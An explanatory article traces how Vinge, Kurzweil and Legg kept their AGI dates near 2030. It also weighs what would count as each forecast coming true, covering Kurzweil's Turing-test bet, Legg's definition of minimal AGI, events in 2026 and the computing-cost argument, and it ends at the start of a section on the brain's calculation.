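# Legg's 2028, Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2030: AI forecasts that kept their dates for decades

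## What Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg said, from 1993 to 2026

Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each named a year close to 2030 for the arrival of intelligence at or above human level, and each kept to it for a long time. Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came later than 2030. Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early reading machines for blind people and joined Google in 2012, has forecast since 1999 that computers will pass for human in conversation by 2029. Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind. By his own account, in about 1999 he settled on 2025. Since 2009 he has forecast 2028.

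These were minority views when the three men formed them. In a survey in the 2000s, 26 contributors to a US National Science Foundation-backed volume on emerging technologies gave a median date of 2085 for AI matching the human brain in function. By autumn 2026, senior executives at OpenAI and Nvidia were saying that this had already happened.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Even a very strong chess program does not qualify. People define the term more or less strictly, and whether a forecast comes true depends a good deal on the definition. One proposed standard is the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950. Judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

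The term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which an equation stops giving finite answers. In technology forecasts it means a time when minds greater than ours drive change so fast that people living before it cannot predict what follows. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in something like this sense in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, and Vinge made it popular.

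Much of this history depends on the difference between a forecast's mode, median and mean. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that something happens in 2030, 30% that it happens in 2035 and 30% that it happens in 2060. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2030. The median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%, is 2035. The mean, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is about 2040, because the 30% chance of 2060 raises it. All three are honest answers to "when do you expect it?", although the mode and the mean are about ten years apart.

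### Vernor Vinge

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, but he gave no year.

Vinge named a year a decade later, in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper he gave in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He opened by claiming that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had objected that AI enthusiasts had been promising this sort of thing within thirty years for the previous thirty years. Because a forecast that is always thirty years away can never be proved wrong, Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this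 event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge was forecasting the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he listed four ways it might happen. A computer might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence. A large network might do so together with its users. The link between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biology might improve the human brain directly. His forecast is broader than Kurzweil's or Legg's because AGI running on a computer is only one of these routes. It is also more demanding, because a machine that only matched people would not satisfy it.

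Vinge's 2030 is the end of a 25-year range, whereas Legg's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 are central guesses, so the three dates are not matching predictions. Vinge didn't name a most likely year, and the middle of his range is 2017, about a decade before the other two dates. He also didn't say what probability he meant by "surprised". A reader might take it to mean a 5% chance on each side of the range or a 15% chance, which would be rather different forecasts.

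Vinge republished the essay with annotations in 2003 and wrote that he still thought the range reasonable. Its early end, 2005, passed two years later, which left only 2030 to restate. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe, but he thought people should also plan for its absence. In one of his scenarios, ageing enthusiasts in 2045 wondered why it had not happened. In 2009 he told the magazine *H+* that he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030, and he held to that year in 2010.

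He died on 20 March 2024, aged 79. ChatGPT had been public for sixteen months, and his range had six years still to run.

### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's first published forecast of human-level AI was much vaguer than the date that made him famous, 2029. In the chronology that ends *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would first pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070, a range with 2029 near its early end.

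In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil replaced the window with specific years, giving a chapter each to his forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. For 2019 he forecast widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, but in versions that knowledgeable observers would not accept. For 2029 he forecast that computers would routinely pass apparently valid versions, while people would still argue about whether machine intelligence equalled human intelligence in all its diversity.

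Kurzweil has never attached a probability to 2029, though he has always written as if he were confident. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules the two men agreed on.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added a second date. Kurzweil wrote that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, and he set the singularity, which he expects to transform society, at 2045. He expects people to merge with their machines during the roughly sixteen years in between. Readers often confuse the two dates, for example by placing Kurzweil's singularity in 2029. Vinge expected the singularity to follow soon after the first superhuman mind, so his 2030 is roughly the latest date for both.

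Kurzweil repeated both dates in books, talks and interviews over the next two decades. At the SXSW festival in 2017 he called 2029 "the consistent date I have predicted" for when a machine would pass a valid Turing test, and he equated passing it with human-level intelligence.

In 2024 Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* and told *The Guardian* that he still expected both human-level intelligence and AGI by 2029. He defined human-level intelligence as the ability of the most skilled people in a given field. He said AI would reach it in most fields by 2029, though it might take a few more years to write prizewinning screenplays or produce deep new philosophy. He defined AGI as a machine that could do everything any person can do, and do it better. He added that 2029 now looked conservative, since Elon Musk was predicting AGI within two years.

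That is much more than he forecast in 1999. He kept the year but changed the event from a machine that judges take for human to one that outdoes every human at everything. Kurzweil could reply that he always thought a properly run Turing test required the full range of human intelligence, and that he had only spelled this out. This is partly fair, since his 1999 forecast did distinguish valid tests from weak ones. But in the same book he allowed that people might keep arguing over whether the machines that passed were really our equals, and his 2024 description leaves little room for such an argument. In 2026 he still gave 2029 as the date.

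### Shane Legg

Legg's record is the most useful of the three, because he is the only one who wrote down probabilities, and he did it early.

In December 2009, Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and DeepMind did not yet exist. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that sceptics would deny it when it happened. He now put the mode at about 2025 and the mean at 2028, with a 90% region from 2018 to 2036. He said he had not grown more pessimistic. When he wrote out the whole distribution, he found that the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the mean.

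Legg has given two dates for the start of his prediction. At the end of 2009 he wrote of "the last 10 years", which points to 1999, and a year later he named 1999 as the starting point of his longest-running prediction. In October 2023, however, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his view in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The written statements deserve more weight because he made them about a decade after the event, while the interview came more than two decades after it, and because one of them gives the year explicitly. The prediction therefore probably dates from about 1999. He may have become convinced of the reasoning in 2001, or he may have misremembered. Either way, the prediction was about ten years old when he first gave a probability distribution for it.

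Readers immediately challenged the distribution. Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, doubted that other people of similar ability and knowledge would agree, and told Legg that he needed to explain why they didn't if he was putting 90% on an eighteen-year window. Legg answered that he knew few people who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that he did not expect cognitive science to contribute much to AGI.

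The numbers themselves fit together well. Legg later described the curve as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. Such a curve climbs quickly to its peak and falls away slowly, with a long tail of late dates. For a log-normal waiting time:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2010, Legg's mode is 15 years away and his mean is 18. In a lognormal curve, the mean divided by the mode is e^(1.5σ²). Setting this equal to 18/15 gives σ ≈ 0.35 and a median of about 17 years, or 2027. The shortest range that holds 90% of the curve runs from 2018 to about 2037, within a year of the region he published. On this curve, the probability that AGI arrives by 2028 is about 57%, and it reaches 90% in about 2036.

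In 2011 an interviewer sent Legg and a number of other researchers the same questions about AI risk. Asked to assume no wars or disasters, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050.

The middle number is still 2028, but it was Legg's mean in 2009 and is his median here. The year by which he was 90% sure had moved from about 2036 to 2050, while the year by which he saw a 10% chance had moved from about 2021 to 2018. The range between those two years had doubled, from about sixteen years to thirty-two, so he was much less certain than when he wrote the blog post.

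On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote in his annual review that his prediction was unchanged, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. This does not match the dates he had given the interviewer. A log-normal curve through 2018, 2028 and 2050 has its mode in about 2022 and its mean in the early 2030s. A log-normal curve cannot have both its median and its mean in 2028, because its long tail makes the mean later than the median. The informality of an email interview could explain this, and a gap of a year or two between median and mean would hardly matter. It is harder to explain by rounding why the interview's last date, 2050, is fourteen years later than the review's curve implies. It seems likely that Legg had 2028 in his head and gave it when asked for a central date, without checking again whether it was the median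 or the mean.

He made two further predictions in 2011 that can now be checked. One, in the December post, was that an "impressive proto-AGI" would exist within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had built separate systems that learned each of these abilities, but no one had combined them. DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned images, held conversations and controlled a robot arm. Even if Gato is generously counted as the system he described, it came more than two years late.

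The other was his reply when the interviewer asked what milestone would lead him to expect human-level AI within five years. Legg said that we would be getting close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. In 2015 DeepMind published an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It did not meet Legg's milestone, because the researchers trained a new network for each game and nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

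In an October 2023 interview with Patel, Legg gave the forecast in its modern form, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He joked that in 2029 somebody would tell him he had been wrong, when all he had ever said was 50%. From then on the forecast is just this median, without the mode and mean. He had given the same median in 2011.

Legg's definition of the event also became more precise. In December 2025 the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry interviewed him, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives his definitions. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and Legg would accept that it had arrived only after teams of testers had searched for weak points for months and found none. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including the kind that produces new scientific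 theories and symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

The 50% applies to the lower of these two bars. His 2009 phrase, "roughly human level", could mean either one, though it fits an ordinary person's abilities more naturally than Einstein's. If he meant the higher bar in 2009, the forecast has become easier to satisfy without its year changing. He would presumably reply that he meant a typical human all along, but nothing he wrote in 2009 settles which bar he meant.

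By September 2026, people were arguing publicly about what counts as AGI. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, had announced the age of AGI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed. Legg, who in 2009 had expected to be the one announcing AGI to disbelieving sceptics, disagreed. He told the *Financial Times*, as CNA reported on 16 September, that it was premature to declare AGI achieved and that he remained "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that he did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

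Ten weeks later, on 25 November 2026, Legg changed his estimate, putting the probability of AGI before 2028 above 50% and then at about 65%. Inc. Russia reported the change as a rise from 50% to 65%, alongside two weeks of scientific results that researchers had produced with AI. The most striking was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof on 20 November with the company's model Claude. It ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks on 27 November, two days after Legg spoke, and all the main ones succeeded.

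A Daily Maverick column, *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), describes two other developments that month that could have influenced Legg. On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier rate, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% probability that systems able to automate virtually all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Legg's figure is at the top of that range, but for a less demanding event. Which of these developments influenced him, if any, is a matter of inference.

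The size of the revision depends on the meaning of "by 2028", his usual wording. "Before 2028" means by the end of 2027. If "by 2028" means the same, he added fifteen points over ten weeks for an unchanged deadline. If it means by the end of 2028, he also brought the deadline forward by a year, and the true change is larger than fifteen points.

Legg's median is no longer 2028. He now gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so his median must be earlier. If the chance of arrival were the same in each of the thirteen months that remained, the probability would pass 50% in about August 2027, though Legg has not named a month and the chance need not be constant. He had used 2028 since 2009, first as his mean and then as his median.

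The table sets out the main statements in order of date.

| Date of statement | Forecaster | Event | Year given | What the year is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2020–2070 | A range |
| 1993, 2003 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | The range outside which he would be surprised |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests | 2029 | A single year, no probability |
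| About 1999 to 2009 | Legg | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 | A single year, which he later called his mode |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Turing test; singularity | End of the 2020s; 2045 | Single dates, no probability |
| 2009, 2010 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | The latest year that would not surprise him |
| December 2009 | Legg | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025; 2028; 2018–2036 | Mode; mean; 90% region |
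| 2011, interview | Legg | Human-level machine intelligence | 2018; 2028; 2050 | 10%, 50% and 90% points |
| December 2011 | Legg | Human-level AGI | 2025; 2028 | Mode; mean |
| October 2023 | Legg | AGI | 2028 | Median |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | Human-level intelligence and AGI | 2029 | A single year, which he called conservative |
| December 2025, September 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI | 2028 | Median |
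| November 2026 | Legg | AGI | Before 2028 | About 65% probability |

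## What would make each forecast come true, and how near it is at the end of 2026

The three forecasts describe different events, any one of which could happen without the other two. Kurzweil's requires a computer that can pass for a person in long conversations. Legg's requires a computer that can do every mental task that most people can do, with no gaps that a determined tester can find. Vinge forecast minds greater than any human's, and he didn't insist that they be computers.

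### Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast is the easiest to settle, because he and Mitchell Kapor agreed on the rules in advance. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

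*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. A committee of three runs it: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and a third person with a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three "foils", people the judges don't know who try to come across as human. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each foil and two hours with the computer, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all. Everyone may lie about their life history.

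The computer then has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

Even a perfect imitation would pass the ranking test only about 56% of the time. The judges would have nothing to go on and would rank the four candidates at random. If the medians never tied, the computer would finish in the top two exactly half the time. Ties raise this to 9/16 when all the possible rankings are counted. (A computer that passes this test also passes the other one, provided each judge calls human everyone except the candidate ranked last.) A session consists of at least three such trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor didn't specify how many the computer has to win, so the committee's decision on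 this could settle the bet. A perfect imitation would win at least two out of three about 59% of the time, and all three about 18% of the time.

Kurzweil can improve his odds by trying more than once. Any committee member who finds the money may call a session before the final one in 2029, and Kurzweil needs only one pass to win. A failure in an earlier session, such as one in 2027, would not win the bet for Kapor.

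Kurzweil and Kapor will probably need to rewrite the rule that judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". Taken literally, it now excludes nearly everyone. They may amend any rule that proves infeasible.

The best evidence that a computer could pass comes from experiments that cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. A judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, on a split screen, then had to choose which was the human (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the model half the time. Jones and Bergen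 recruited 126 undergraduates for one study and 158 people from Prolific, an online survey platform, for another, and assigned them at random to judge or to play the human.

Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers told it to play an introverted young person fluent in internet slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes as statistically indistinguishable from the people it was compared with. Without a persona, the two models got 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 21%.

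Five minutes is a short conversation, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa's score is the most informative because LLaMa was tested at both lengths, and tripling the time did not lower its score. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had in the five-minute test, but the model and the length of the conversation both changed, so it's hard to know which was responsible.

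Other researchers have found much the same. *Who are you?* (2026), which reviews earlier Turing-test studies, describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. The players guessed right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when their partner was a bot. In September, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reported that a language model had passed a three-party test in Finnish at the University of Helsinki. Since 83% of the participants already used language models at least monthly, the result can't be explained by judges who had never used a chatbot.

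None of these experiments meets the terms of the bet. Their longest conversations lasted an eighth of the time each judge would have with each candidate. The judges were students and paid volunteers who mostly made small talk, whereas Kapor or his nominee will help choose the bet's judges and write their instructions. The models could still play the character the researchers gave them, since the rules let every candidate invent a past.

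Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In June 2014 the organisers of a London event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Kurzweil published a transcript of his own conversation with it to show how poor it was. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he did not claim to have won his bet and expected a long period of dubious claims. Some of those claims rest on a misreading of Turing, who wrote that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* points out that this was a prediction about progress, not the standard for passing.

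Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win anyway. Matthew Barnett posted a question about the bet on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In an October 2025 copy of Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%. A perfect imitation would have only a 59% chance in a single session if it had to win two trials out of three. The forecasters may have expected several sessions, or a computer that judges find more convincing than real people, as they did GPT-4.5. For a related question about a long test with informed judges who try hard to expose the machine, the median date was May 2029.

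Winning the bet would not show that a machine has human-level intelligence, although Kurzweil has long treated the two as the same. Jones and Bergen's judges tended to choose as the human whichever partner made small spelling mistakes or didn't know things. Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the kind of problem-solving Turing probably had in mind.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast also covers a harder event, which the bet would not decide. In June 2024 he emailed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, who had taken a recent interview to mean that Kurzweil was putting the date back. In the email, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil denied having revised or redefined anything. He still expected an AI that could do any cognitive task an educated person can do by 2029, though he added that matching the best human poets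 might take longer. This bar is lower than the one he gave *The Guardian* that year, a machine that does everything better than anyone, and much closer to Legg's.

### Legg's search for gaps

Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages, The Decoder reports. The system must first pass a set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of how it works then spend months looking for anything ordinary that it can't do.

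The search matters more than the battery because a developer can train a system on any published list of tasks, and the people who draw up a list will leave out abilities so ordinary that nobody thinks to write them down. The system fails if testers find one thing that most people can do and it can't. Finding nothing doesn't prove that it has no such gaps, because the result depends on how hard the testers looked. The search also takes months, so a system released in the autumn of 2027 might not finish the test until 2028. That could matter for a forecast about what happens "before 2028", depending on whether Legg counts from the release or from the end of the search.

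In September 2026 he said it was premature to claim that AGI had been achieved, but he was applying a stricter standard than many of the people who had claimed it. According to CNA, Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal version.

Demis Hassabis, his co-founder at DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists some remaining weaknesses that he named in an April interview. Current models don't learn continuously. A person starting a job learns things in the first week that they use in the second, but a model doesn't automatically update its underlying knowledge when it meets something new. Models also lose track of information over long conversations and still make basic mistakes in logic. Most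 people do reasonably well at all of this, so each weakness could make a system fail Legg's second stage.

Newer models have not clearly closed these gaps. In early December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, reviewed the latest frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He concluded in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older Anthropic model for most things. This is one user's opinion, but Legg's test would expose that sort of unevenness.

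### What would count as Vinge's event

Vinge proposed no test for his forecast. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence and left readers to recognise the result. He explained what he meant most fully in his symposium paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity from strong. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs much faster. A strongly superhuman mind is better in a way that speed alone can't supply, though he admitted that he couldn't say precisely how. He asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Since he called both kinds superhuman, either would presumably satisfy his forecast.

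Vinge wrote in the same paper that he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already, in 1993, get top marks in any written intelligence test in existence. Yet he would have been surprised to see the event he forecast before 2005. So for Vinge, it was not enough that a person with a computer could outscore everyone without one.

Vinge expected minds greater than ours to take over research and make still better minds, each step faster than the last. Before that, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, technological unemployment to finally arrive, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever more quickly. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers responsible for it. If such minds existed, people would notice within months, because the runaway progress would be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

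By this standard, November 2026 is the closest the world has come. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, and solutions to several problems in combinatorics, all within ten days. A 16-year-old produced some of the combinatorics solutions by running her own AI system from a laptop. The Riemann proof is the strongest of these results.

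How Levent Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the proof bears directly on Vinge's question. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they worked together for about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search towards particular lines of attack and Claude proposing and developing the arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

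Computers have confirmed that the proof is correct, but other mathematicians who study it also can't yet follow the whole argument. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof by machine and found no errors in any of its 175,187 files. He then began writing an explanation for human readers with help from three AI systems. The guide's second version ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

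Alpöge's work with Claude falls short of Vinge's third route, in which the link between user and machine becomes so close that the user is effectively superhuman. One could argue that the two together already qualify, because they did something that mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years. But Alpöge can't follow his own proof, so he has not become more intelligent in the way that Vinge described, and the partnership was superhuman at only one subject. VentureBeat draws a similar line, noting that people still choose the problems, supply the opening strategies and have to make sense of the results.

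The feedback that Vinge thought essential has begun in a limited way. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, says AI systems that help develop their successors have sped up the company's work. But he said human oversight would remain essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Vinge's event requires machines to drive the research, and by Kavukcuoglu's account people still do.

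### Who says AGI is here, and when others expect it

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, and Hassabis's estimate of 2028 or 2029 implies that he does too. Their colleague Kavukcuoglu says there is no universally agreed definition. Brockman and Huang can therefore be right by a looser definition without any of the three forecasts having come true, which makes their claim hard to refute and not very informative.

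In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029 and listed five things that an AI would have to be able to do. The last was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, into a form that a computer can verify (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). The Riemann proof comes close to this. It assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, so every published result that it relies on must also have a machine-checked proof, either in Lean's existing library or in the new files. But a single project, however large, doesn't test whether an AI can do this for arbitrary proofs.

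Other forecasters mostly give later dates than Legg. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, collects the estimates in the table below.

| Forecasters | Asked in | Event | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, by a four-part definition that includes robotics | 2029 | 2033 |
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts survey) | 2023 | Machines do every task better or more cheaply than people | Early 2030s | 2047 |
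| Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters | 2023 | AGI | About 2029 | Not given |
| 33 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute tournament) | 2022 | AGI, by the Metaculus definition | 2048 | Not given |

These events differ from Legg's in some ways that should make them come later and in others that should make them come earlier. Metaculus requires general robotic ability, which minimal AGI does not include and which lags behind the rest of AI, so its date should be later than Legg's for that reason alone. But its definition leaves out long independent projects and original scientific ideas, and as 80,000 Hours points out, a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

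The AI researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2079, even though an occupation is a set of tasks. Their forecasts have also tended to be too late. In 2022 they thought that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines doing every task moved thirteen years earlier.

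All of these estimates predate the results of autumn 2026, most by several years. The Metaculus date is the best guide to recent opinion, but its forecasters had moved their median two years later over the previous twelve months, while Legg kept his where it was. In September he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, which is more confident than any estimate in the table, although the event he forecasts is easier to achieve than most of the others.

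### A system that proves theorems and fails at simple things

AI systems in 2026 can solve hard mathematical problems and still make elementary mistakes. An extreme case would be a system that settles open conjectures but can't reliably track who is in the room during a short story, or remember a change someone made to a shopping list an hour earlier.

The system would fail Legg's test for minimal AGI. Most people can follow a story and update a shopping list, and Legg's testers would quickly find that the system can't do either. Its theorems wouldn't count towards minimal AGI, since most people can't prove them, but they would count towards full AGI, which covers exceptional work such as new scientific theories. The system would therefore meet part of the standard for full AGI before it met the standard for minimal AGI. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, but the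 gap could be much shorter if everyday abilities arrive last.

In Kurzweil's bet, the system would have to hide its mathematical talent, since a judge who received a flawless research-level proof in seconds would know that a machine had written it. Its mistakes would not necessarily give it away, because the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments often took ignorance for a sign of humanity, but mistakes that no person makes could. A judge might never run into one in fifteen minutes of small talk. In two hours, a judge who knew where such systems go wrong could tell it a story and ask who was left in the room. I. J. Good, the British mathematician whom Vinge quotes on machines that design better machines, would not have accepted this system either, because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.

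Vinge's own reasoning requires less of a machine. The runaway he described depends on a machine that is better than people at designing its successors, and designing AI systems is much more like mathematics than like everyday tasks such as shopping. A system that was excellent at research but very poor at such tasks could therefore bring about Vinge's event while Legg's testers were still finding things it couldn't do.

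## The argument that produced the dates: computing power, data and algorithms

All three dates depend on the growth of computing power. The amount of calculation that a dollar buys has risen exponentially for about a century. Anyone who expects this to continue can estimate how much calculation the human brain does and work out when a cheap computer will do as much. On this argument, researchers should then soon find the right algorithms. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote an early version of the argument in 1974. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the hardware trend, and Legg came across the argument in Kurzweil's 1999 book.

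### Computing power per dollar

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. The line curved upwards on his logarithmic chart, where a constant doubling time would have produced a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

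Computer chips were only the latest of five technologies on the chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected chipmakers to run out of ways to shrink flat circuits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He explained the curve by feedback: better computers help engineers to design still better ones. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount of money people spend on computing. Kurzweil assumed that:

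- V = c₁W, so computing power rises in step with knowledge
- N = c₃e^(c₄t), so spending grows exponentially
- dW/dt = c₂NV, so knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people do

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, and the solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)], which is a double exponential. Kurzweil made a mistake in the 2001 algebra and got a slower curve, in which the exponent grows with the square of time. He gave the correct equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The weak point is the first assumption, because it doesn't allow for improvements getting harder as engineers use up the easy ones.

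Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that his own data had persuaded him there was some evidence for the double exponential, but that the trend was unlikely to last much longer.

Legg was right about that. Growth has stayed exponential since 2000, but it has not accelerated. In Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000 and about 10^16 in 2023. In October 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, then the fastest consumer graphics card, for $1,599. It does about 8 × 10^13 calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about four times as many in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks can use. Even at the higher figure, $1,000 bought about 2 × 10^14 calculations a second, roughly a fiftieth of what the formula gives for 2023. That is one doubling every seventeen months since 2000, while the doublings on Kurzweil's curve took less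 than a year by 2023.

A doubling time of seventeen months is close to the long-run average. In a talk in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), Kurzweil said that computing per constant dollar had increased 75 quadrillion times since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every eighteen months. *The Singularity Is Near* applied the same law to many other technologies, and *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of picking the ones that fitted. This criticism matters less for the dates, which depend only on the computing trend.

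### How much calculation the brain does

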